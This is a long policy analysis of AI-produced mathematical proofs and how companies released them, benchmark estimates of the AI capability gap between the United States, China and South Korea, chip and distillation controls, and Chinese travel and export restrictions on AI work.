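There is a case for the delay, since mathematicians had been complaining for weeks about rushed releases and OpenAI was trying different ways of releasing results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three of them. OpenAI simply published the new mathematics, published the computer science while outside experts prepared an explanation, and left the physics to the committee. It also said it would not seek academic credit for its models.

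But the company had already announced the physics result, so withholding the text kept other experts from answering an unchecked claim without protecting anyone from it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the announcement a publicity stunt and objects to OpenAI's description of one part as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. The construction has no Higgs field, which that theory needs. This objection is strong, and Woit could have made it a month earlier if the text had been public. Woit also denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. That objection is weaker, because the committee found that the Lean code matches the first part, and Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, calls the proof a "very important milestone".

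OpenAI also kept the model private. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrates the proof but calls the lack of general access to the model a major problem for open science.

### What mathematicians asked for

On 2 June more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which says that companies release results "on market timelines" and have a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Michael Harris of Columbia, a co-author of the declaration, said the laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death", according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*.

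Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text. The signatories argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to explain new ideas or cite earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems that AI may now solve first. Within a week the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

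OpenAI responded on 21 September with *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement that it would work with an independent group of mathematicians. The group, AGMAI, asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It then published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before OpenAI released the manuscripts.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
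|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Carried on, and plans to continue |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Disclose the reasoning, time and cost | Published some summaries of the reasoning and estimates of compute |
| Use an archive that no AI company controls | Used GitHub and is exploring community-run alternatives |
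| Write proofs in Lean as far as possible | Provided Lean versions of many proofs |

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, focused on the first request. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association is right that OpenAI ignored what the advisers wanted most. But AGMAI also wrote detailed advice for companies that go ahead anyway, and OpenAI followed much of it. OpenAI's record got worse with Yang–Mills, when AGMAI publicly called for the immediate release of the details.

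Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. The comparison is fair on length, but people wrote that classification and could explain their own parts to others. Mathematicians have to work out the explanation of the Riemann proof afterwards.

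OpenAI also says it publishes because the world should know how fast AI is improving. Even experts needed this information. According to thezvi, Terence Tao, one of the medallists, suggested only 35 days before the Riemann announcement that a proof might come in 2050. Keeping people informed is a good reason to announce results quickly, but it doesn't justify withholding the details.

### Where the private money goes

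Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The Chinese figure understates the country's effort because it leaves out state investment funds. Neither figure shows how much went to science, since most of the money is for general models and the computers that run them.

Companies competing for this money have an obvious reason to publicize their scientific results, but it is hard to prove that a theorem attracts investors. Anthropic announced the Riemann proof a day after its share sale, and according to Alpöge's timeline, the work was complete on 16 November. The company could have announced the proof earlier if it had wanted to raise the sale price, though the news may have increased the shares' value afterwards.

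The companies have also been building up their science businesses. According to Republic of Science, by late 2025 Altman was calling science the application of AI that most excited him for the next ten years, and Anthropic had launched a version of Claude for the life sciences. OpenAI has since offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, in addition to what it gives Genesis.

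Start-ups are trying to automate experiments. Liam Fedus left his job as an OpenAI vice-president to co-found a company that is building an autonomous laboratory for scientific discovery. Republic of Science put American venture investment in autonomous laboratories at about $1 billion in late 2025. Even if investors spent all of that in one year, it would be well under 1% of the country's private AI investment.

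### Why mathematics is a poor guide to the laboratory

OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on one problem because each agent could test its ideas on a computer. The same number of agents designing drugs would soon have to wait for laboratory tests, which already slow that field. A laboratory result is also less conclusive than a proof check in Lean, because a sample can be contaminated or another team may fail to reproduce the effect.

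Even new "virtual cell" models, which predict how cells respond to drugs, need experiments on real cells to confirm their predictions, according to Stanford HAI. The institute also found that AI agents did badly at research tasks that need no laboratory. On PaperArena, which tests the ability to answer research questions, the best agent scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. That comparison is out of date because models have improved greatly since 2025. Laboratory delays will last longer than the agents' weaknesses, because better models can't make cells grow faster, although they may lead to better experiments.

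Model size also matters less in some of these fields. GPN-Star, a genetics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. This helps explain how universities and governments can still build most specialised models with far less compute than the companies have. When companies create scientific data, they often work with public institutions. Meta, for example, worked with national laboratories on a dataset of more than 100 million chemical calculations.

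Weather forecasting is an exception, and companies lead in building the models. Public agencies have collected decades of observations, and developers can check every forecast against the next day's weather for free. One recent model produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. DeepMind worked with the US National Hurricane Center on a system that predicted Hurricane Melissa's path better than human experts did. Companies will therefore probably advance fastest in sciences where data are plentiful and testing is cheap. The Riemann proof is little reason to expect the same speed in drug development.

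## How far apart the three countries are

Researchers compare countries by giving their models the same tests, because famous proofs are a poor measure of the gap. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

### Two ways to measure a gap

A capability gap can be a difference in scores on one date, or the time a follower takes to reach the leader's old score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports both. On 3 December, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 31 points lower, at 337. The first closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about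 three months behind.

The measured lag depends on the day. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, has grown by a day every day since, and will drop suddenly when a stronger open-weight model appears. The method is also retrospective, because nobody can know how long China needs to match Fable 5.2 until it does.

Score gaps need even more care, because each test has its own scale. In March Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, so voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little, because these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted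 1,000 points from every model, no vote or ranking would change, but the lead would become 8.4%.

### The estimates for 2026

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a very different result a month later. CAISI (2026) assigned each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modelled the chance of success as σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then scaled ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

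OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The Chinese model performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models on cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks, so it was four to seven months behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

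In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Date (2026) | Source | Test | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford HAI | Arena votes | Score difference, US and China | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| April | CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields | Time lag, US and China | About 8 months |
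| July | UK AISI | Cybersecurity tasks | Time lag, closed and open | 4–7 months |
| October | Barry | Epoch's cybersecurity index | Time lag, closed and open | 6–7 months |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | Score difference, US and China | 18 points |
| December | Raschka | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | Time lag, closed and open | 93 days |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open models lag are also roughly estimates of China's lag. They would overstate it if a Chinese company had a better closed model. One did on Arena in March, but it led the best open model by only ten points.

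### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or choose to report the tests on which their models do well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, rather than eight. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's findings call for caution because it is an arm of one of the competing governments. But it fixed its tests before seeing the results and also reported that DeepSeek's model was often cheaper to use than a comparable American one.

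Artificial Analysis' index shows how much the choice of test can matter. In late October the company moved 60% of the index's weight to private questions or hidden answers and gave practical tasks more weight. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Fable 5.2 then widened the gap to 18 points. About half of the November gap therefore came from switching to a different, possibly better, test rather than from any change in the models.

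The gap also varies by field. In CAISI's April tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro almost equalled GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but solved only 32% of the cybersecurity tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. In a joint test that summer, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Differences between models tend to be larger on long tasks because an error at one step can spoil everything after it.

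A month of lag also represents a larger capability gap when the leaders are improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months in 2026, or 8 points on its general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 166 on that index, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The Fable series thus gained 8 points in ten weeks, as much as the average four-month gap. The blogger thezvi describes this in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now". China can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows.

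### Where South Korea stands

Comparable figures for Korean models are scarce, so it is hard to tell how close they are to the domestic contest's 95% target. None of the estimates above covers Korea, and Stanford HAI's chart of eight leading developers on Arena includes no Korean company.

Shin Jin-woo, a professor at the Korean science university KAIST, told The Korea Herald that the gap is "closer to half a year". Shin was speaking mainly about China, and based the figure on how long Korean developers need to reproduce published advances. This is different from a lag in test scores, and it is a poor measure of the gap with American companies, which publish little about how they build their best models.

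EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) cites Stanford's count of notable models released in 2025: 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The count measures output, not quality, so the vice minister's hope of coming close to the best Chinese open models is a better clue to the gap. It implies that Korean models are still behind the Chinese ones, and further behind the American ones.

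### Scientific tasks

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, the official judges gave perfect scores to models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) adds that an American investor gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot, and all four scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

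This is a great achievement, but a test cannot rank strong models if they all get full marks. Kimi K3, the model Moonshot entered in that test, scored about 39% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems for expert mathematicians, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

Tests in the natural sciences show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, which includes parts of doctoral-level research problems, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. These results would suggest that China has nearly caught up.

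The gap is much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 computing tasks from five scientific fields. Automatic checks determine whether each attempt passes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 34%. With so few tasks the exact difference is uncertain, but 29 points is too large to be due to chance. This test is probably the best direct comparison of American and Chinese general models on scientific work. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on the general version of the test, so American models don't always lead on practical work.

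### What the tests miss

Even in Terminal-Bench-Science, somebody has already chosen the task and knows how to check the answer. Researchers also have to find a question worth asking, notice when an instrument is malfunctioning and decide when to give up. None of the tests measures these abilities, and none involves a physical experiment.

The tests also rate general models on their own, whereas laboratories use them inside larger systems. The Peking University team that settled Anderson's question ran its agents on American models. A Chinese laboratory has no disadvantage in model quality as long as it can keep using Claude. These comparisons also omit specialised models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, so the gap in general models matters to them,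 but so does any gap in specialised tools.

A laboratory may also be unable to run the high-scoring model. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on one server scored about ten points below the leader.

The most serious omission from comparisons of public models is the models that companies haven't released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better internal models than Zhipu and Moonshot. American companies often test a model for months before releasing it, and the Chinese companies use that time to catch up with the public versions. If an American company holds a model back for three months and a Chinese one releases immediately, a three-month lag between public models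 is really six months. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers from China's industry also suspect the real gap is larger. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model suggests they are right, though outsiders can't measure how much larger.

### How chip controls could widen the gap

The United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A developer with fewer chips can try fewer ideas, has to train smaller models or wait longer for large ones, and must split its chips between research and paying customers.

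These percentages count chips by where they are installed. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips that they could not import, using data centres elsewhere in Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

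The shortage is already affecting Chinese developers. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in a November article in The Business Times. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind when its weights came out. If the company stayed that close at every release, its lag would peak just before the next one, at about eight months with a new model every half-year and 14 months with one a year. In practice, it would probably also be further behind at each release.

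DeepSeek is trying to get around the problem by moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion when running a model. Rubin also moves data from memory about five times as fast. China has enough electricity to run many weaker chips, but it still has to manufacture enough of them.

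Tom's Hardware expects these pressures to stretch the gap to as much as nine months. The new rule can't explain the gap that testers measured in November, because Moonshot had already trained its model. The controls may also keep encouraging the efficiency that Graylin sees in Chinese models, and so slow China less than the chip figures suggest.

### How measures against distillation could widen it

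Distillation saves compute because a developer can train on a stronger model's worked answers instead of finding good ones by trial and error. Such answers matter most in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026.

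Observers disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. The blogger thezvi thinks that Kimi K3 clearly learned from Claude but that this is "nothing close to the whole story", since Moonshot also built an unusually large model. This view seems more plausible than either extreme, because even a company that copies from another model needs a great deal of its own engineering and compute to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

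American companies now hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning, so anyone copying a model gets its answers without the method. In October Anthropic also described stronger defences against bulk copying. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such restrictions. These restrictions can't stop all copying, because a copier can pose as a customer and the model has to give customers useful answers.

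CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, has published an argument that if the United States can't stop the copying, it can deny China the chips needed to train on the copied answers and run the resulting models. Each measure would make the other more effective, since a company short of chips needs distillation more. American companies are less united about restricting the open-weight models themselves. In July, 25 of them, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions", but Anthropic did not.

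### Does the United States overestimate China?

According to Qian, repeated tests have put Chinese models months behind US models, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or winning. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In Qian's view, they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole country.

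Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though some famous researchers have returned to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, the big Chinese platforms keep their data to themselves, and laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same Western internet. Qian thinks the fear of losing the race becomes a constant argument against slowing down or regulating AI.

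NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Kimi K3's success as proof that America must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a clip played on a Brookings podcast that China was "trailing substantially".

The best case against Qian starts with the shrinking gap. UK AISI found that the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Qian's own evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so staying within months of the leaders was impressive. The figure of 87 researchers also leaves out everyone who trained in China and never left.

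Some slower changes would not show up in test scores. JPMorganChase expects China to develop comparable technology eventually and advises governments to look beyond current capability. Shin thinks Chinese companies have a structural advantage because they quickly put unfinished models to work and learn from the results. This advantage could matter more if models improve by learning from their users.

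Qian is right about the present, because no broad private test shows China level with the United States. The forecast is harder to judge, because China's lag shrank until the summer but the chip rule may now lengthen it. Some of the fear doesn't depend on who is ahead, though. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which, in a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

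## Secrecy in Chinese and Korean AI work

Every estimate of the gap between countries depends on what developers let outsiders see. If China were hiding its best models, an estimated lag of three to eight months would be too high.

People use the word "secrecy" for at least four different practices:

- unpublished methods, when a developer keeps its training data, code or techniques to itself
- unreleased models, when a developer or a government keeps a finished model private or limits who may use it
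- restricted people, when a state or an employer controls where researchers may travel
- classified programmes, when a state conceals that a project exists or what it is for

A country can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. American frontier developers publish little about their methods and often hold models back for months, and OpenAI withheld the text of a proof. China's leading companies, by contrast, give away model weights, but according to press reports the state decides whether some of their staff may go abroad.

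The quality of the evidence also varies. Anyone can read a published rule, and critics can hold a named official to a statement. Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese travel curbs comes from anonymous sources, who may be right but whose claims readers can't check. The case for a classified Chinese programme rests on inference.

### Travel: from advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) attributes the advice to fears that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress and that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing,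 Shanghai and Zhejiang province issued the warnings, but there was no formal ban.

DeepSeek also reportedly restricted its employees' travel that spring. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether management or the government imposed the restrictions. DeepSeek had about 130 employees and had suddenly become famous, so it had commercial reasons to keep its engineers away from rivals. The case is therefore weak evidence of state policy.

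By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before any trip abroad. Some engineers previously had to report only their travel plans. China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms, but it rarely did so at private companies. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people this covers.

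In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add others over time. A researcher whose family stays in China is less likely to defect, though Bloomberg's sources described a broader aim of stopping know-how from reaching the United States.

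The approval requirement is probably real, although its scale is unknown. The May and September reports both come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed people, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either. But the Wall Street Journal had described a milder version of the policy a year earlier, and the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China while it investigated the company's sale to Meta.

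### The exit-ban rules

China has published one set of travel rules. Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The official summary does not mention technology, but Article 4 of the full text allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English.

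*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stresses that officials may ban someone only for a violation, not merely for working in AI or for a particular company. This is a real limit, but other parts of the regulation weaken it. The violation only has to create a possible danger. The article limits bans for passport fraud to between six months and three years, but sets no maximum for technology violations. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but Article 6 lets them skip this if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

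These rules do not explain the approval requirement, which reportedly applies to people who have broken no law. An older statute might explain it, though Bloomberg's sources did not name the requirement's legal basis. Song and Guan point out that the statute already lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving the country if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

Employers may add their own restrictions. Song and Guan advise companies to review trips by core technical staff in advance and to consider whether a conversation, a laptop or remote access to a system could count as an illegal transfer. They recommend a similar review when an employee plans to join a foreign competitor. A cautious company could easily decide that a conference isn't worth the legal risk, even if the state has no objection.

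### From talks about models to a draft rule

Beijing's plan to control the models themselves also became public through anonymous sources. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 8 July, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund start-ups. The discussions had not yet led to any decisions.

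The main claim in this report turned out to be right. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the proposed bans cover models trained on what China classifies as "core data", AI agents for defence and core government systems, and some tools that write malicious code. Software that helps find security flaws would need a licence if it passed certain thresholds.

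For the largest general models, companies would need a licence to export weights, source code, unpublished designs and training techniques. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ calculations. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
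- The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or usage.

A company could avoid the second threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but a strong model would probably still meet the third. The wording is so broad that even a weaker model might qualify if many people use it.

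Chinese companies could still offer foreigners access to their models through websites and apps without a licence, but installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Weights that are already public would be exempt. New open-weight models are the difficult case because their weights are private until release. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on these before the final rules appear. If officials can delay or refuse an "automatic" licence, they will be able to block the release of China's best open-weight models.

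Part of the policy is already in force. Since 16 October companies have had to register before they sell any of the listed technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases, and Akin considers the scope of the registration requirement unsettled. The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the catalogue a proposal.

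| Date | Measure | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Anonymous sources | Reported |
| May 2026 | Approval for trips by some private-sector staff | Anonymous sources | Reported |
| July 2026 | Talks on limiting foreign access to models | Anonymous sources | Led to a public draft |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for technology violations | Published rule | In force |
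| September 2026 | Approval for trips by some relatives | Anonymous sources | Reported |
| 16 October 2026 | Registration of technology exports | Published rule | In force |
| 16 October 2026 | Bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Published draft | Undecided |

The two published policies could reinforce each other. An exit ban requires a violation of rules such as those on technology exports, and with a longer catalogue, more of what researchers do could count as a violation.

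A commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft export controls should stop malicious groups from using AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. Chinese analysts in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) talk more about preventing the outflow of core technology. The list supports both explanations. Preventing misuse is a good reason to control malicious code, but it doesn't explain why the same draft would restrict exports of technology for making solar cells.

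### Why China can publish models and restrict people

One possible reason for a country to give away a model but restrict its builder's personal travel is that the builder knows much more than the weights reveal. Someone who downloads Kimi doesn't receive the training data or the code that prepared it. A senior engineer knows about both, and about which experiments failed, and that knowledge could save a rival months of work.

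Companies and the state also weigh secrecy differently. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights to win users, attract researchers and earn the trust of foreigners who might otherwise avoid a Chinese product. Security officials gain little from this and worry about leaks. The July talks suggest that the two sides were still negotiating. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to become more secretive. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, some have already begun to keep models closed to make money.

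The controls have not stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the registration rule took effect. As the best open-weight model in the world, it would almost certainly meet the draft's top-ten threshold. The release doesn't prove that Beijing will keep allowing open releases, though, because the draft would exempt anything already public when the final rules arrive, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly.

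Chinese scientific AI has also been fairly open. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published the weights of S1-Omni, and the Peking University team released its Lean proof. But the draft could affect later research agents, which plan tasks, coordinate with other agents and use external tools. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that it covers agents that do all three if they perform well enough. The ministry proposes automatic licences for cross-border joint research, which would protect many collaborations if officials do grant them automatically.

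Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian businesses that build products on Chinese models can keep the versions they have already downloaded but may not get the next ones. South Korea's science minister used the same possibility to argue for a Korean frontier model.

### Three futures for a Chinese Mythos

The draft says little about what Beijing would do at home with a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. In July ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published three imagined outcomes for a fictional Zhipu model called GLM 6.

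In the first, Zhipu publishes the weights a few hours after announcing the model. By the time security specialists discover what it can do, nobody can withdraw it. Businesses around the world adopt it because it is cheap and excellent, while criminals with enough computers use it for attacks, some of them on Chinese companies. The Chinese government accepts the damage but begins testing later models for their ability to attack computers before allowing their release.

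The second follows Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. Ministries and important state companies get GLM 6 first and use it to repair their own systems, while the intelligence service looks for weaknesses abroad. Access then spreads to trusted companies and eventually to everyone else, though officials keep delaying the wider release because none of them wants to be blamed if something goes wrong. In the end the public gets a weakened open version, and Zhipu sells access to the full one.

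In the third, the state keeps the real model for itself and lets Zhipu release only a weakened version. It persuades other laboratories to hand over some of their compute. It also vets the researchers who work on the secret side and makes them surrender their passports. Word of the arrangement leaks, but outsiders have no proof that the model is exceptional until cyberattacks on poorly prepared countries begin.

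Four staff members estimated the chances of each outcome:

| | Open release | Staged access | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan bases the case for staged access on who would gain and lose from an open release. China would get scattered benefits, such as goodwill and cheaper competition for American companies, while the harm would fall on a powerful security service that doesn't want others to have its tools. Jordan doubts that the state would take over completely, because Xi Jinping learned from an earlier crackdown on technology companies that officials can't produce breakthroughs by themselves. Aqib gives more weight to the fact that Beijing let companies publish GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without any obvious scrutiny. Lily questions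 the advice officials receive, since everyone expert enough to brief them has a stake in the industry.

Zhang thinks her colleagues underestimate secrecy. China concealed its early nuclear and satellite programmes, and in the 1960s it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the Americans and Soviets. A model would be easier to hide than a factory. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not which chips it contains or how heavily it uses them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of China's total compute.

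This argument shows that a secret model is feasible but gives little reason to think one exists. The third outcome is also hard to test, since Zhang concedes that outsiders might never find out. A large secret project would take chips from companies that already complain of shortages. Zhang herself considers personnel a difficulty. The country's best AI researchers form a small circle, many have lived abroad, and colleagues would probably notice if several stopped publishing at once.

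The October draft makes an entirely uncontrolled release of a Mythos-class model less likely, because it shows that the state wants to license such exports. It is weaker evidence on whether China would choose staged access or a state monopoly, since an export rule controls what leaves the country and both of those outcomes depend on who may use the model inside it. Chinese legal experts who met in May proposed a tiered system that addresses domestic access more directly, according to a summary Reuters found in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and the state would either keep the most sensitive models within China or bar their public release. The government has not adopted the proposal.

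### What open sources can reveal

Researchers outside China have long followed its AI work through what its scientists publish. For *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a database of people, institutions and research from public Chinese sources and described work at some 30 organisations. They found enough to propose a permanent monitoring system, which suggests that China was not concealing much of its mainstream research at the time. They also warned that they might have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight".

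Their method works well for research that scientists want colleagues to know about, but poorly for anything officials classify. A lack of publications is also ambiguous, because a company may stop publishing for commercial reasons. The most useful signs would be changes that are hard to hide, such as several well-known researchers leaving their fields at once or a large cluster of chips with no apparent customer. Even these would show only that something had changed, and a foreign analyst might mistake an ordinary business project for a military one.

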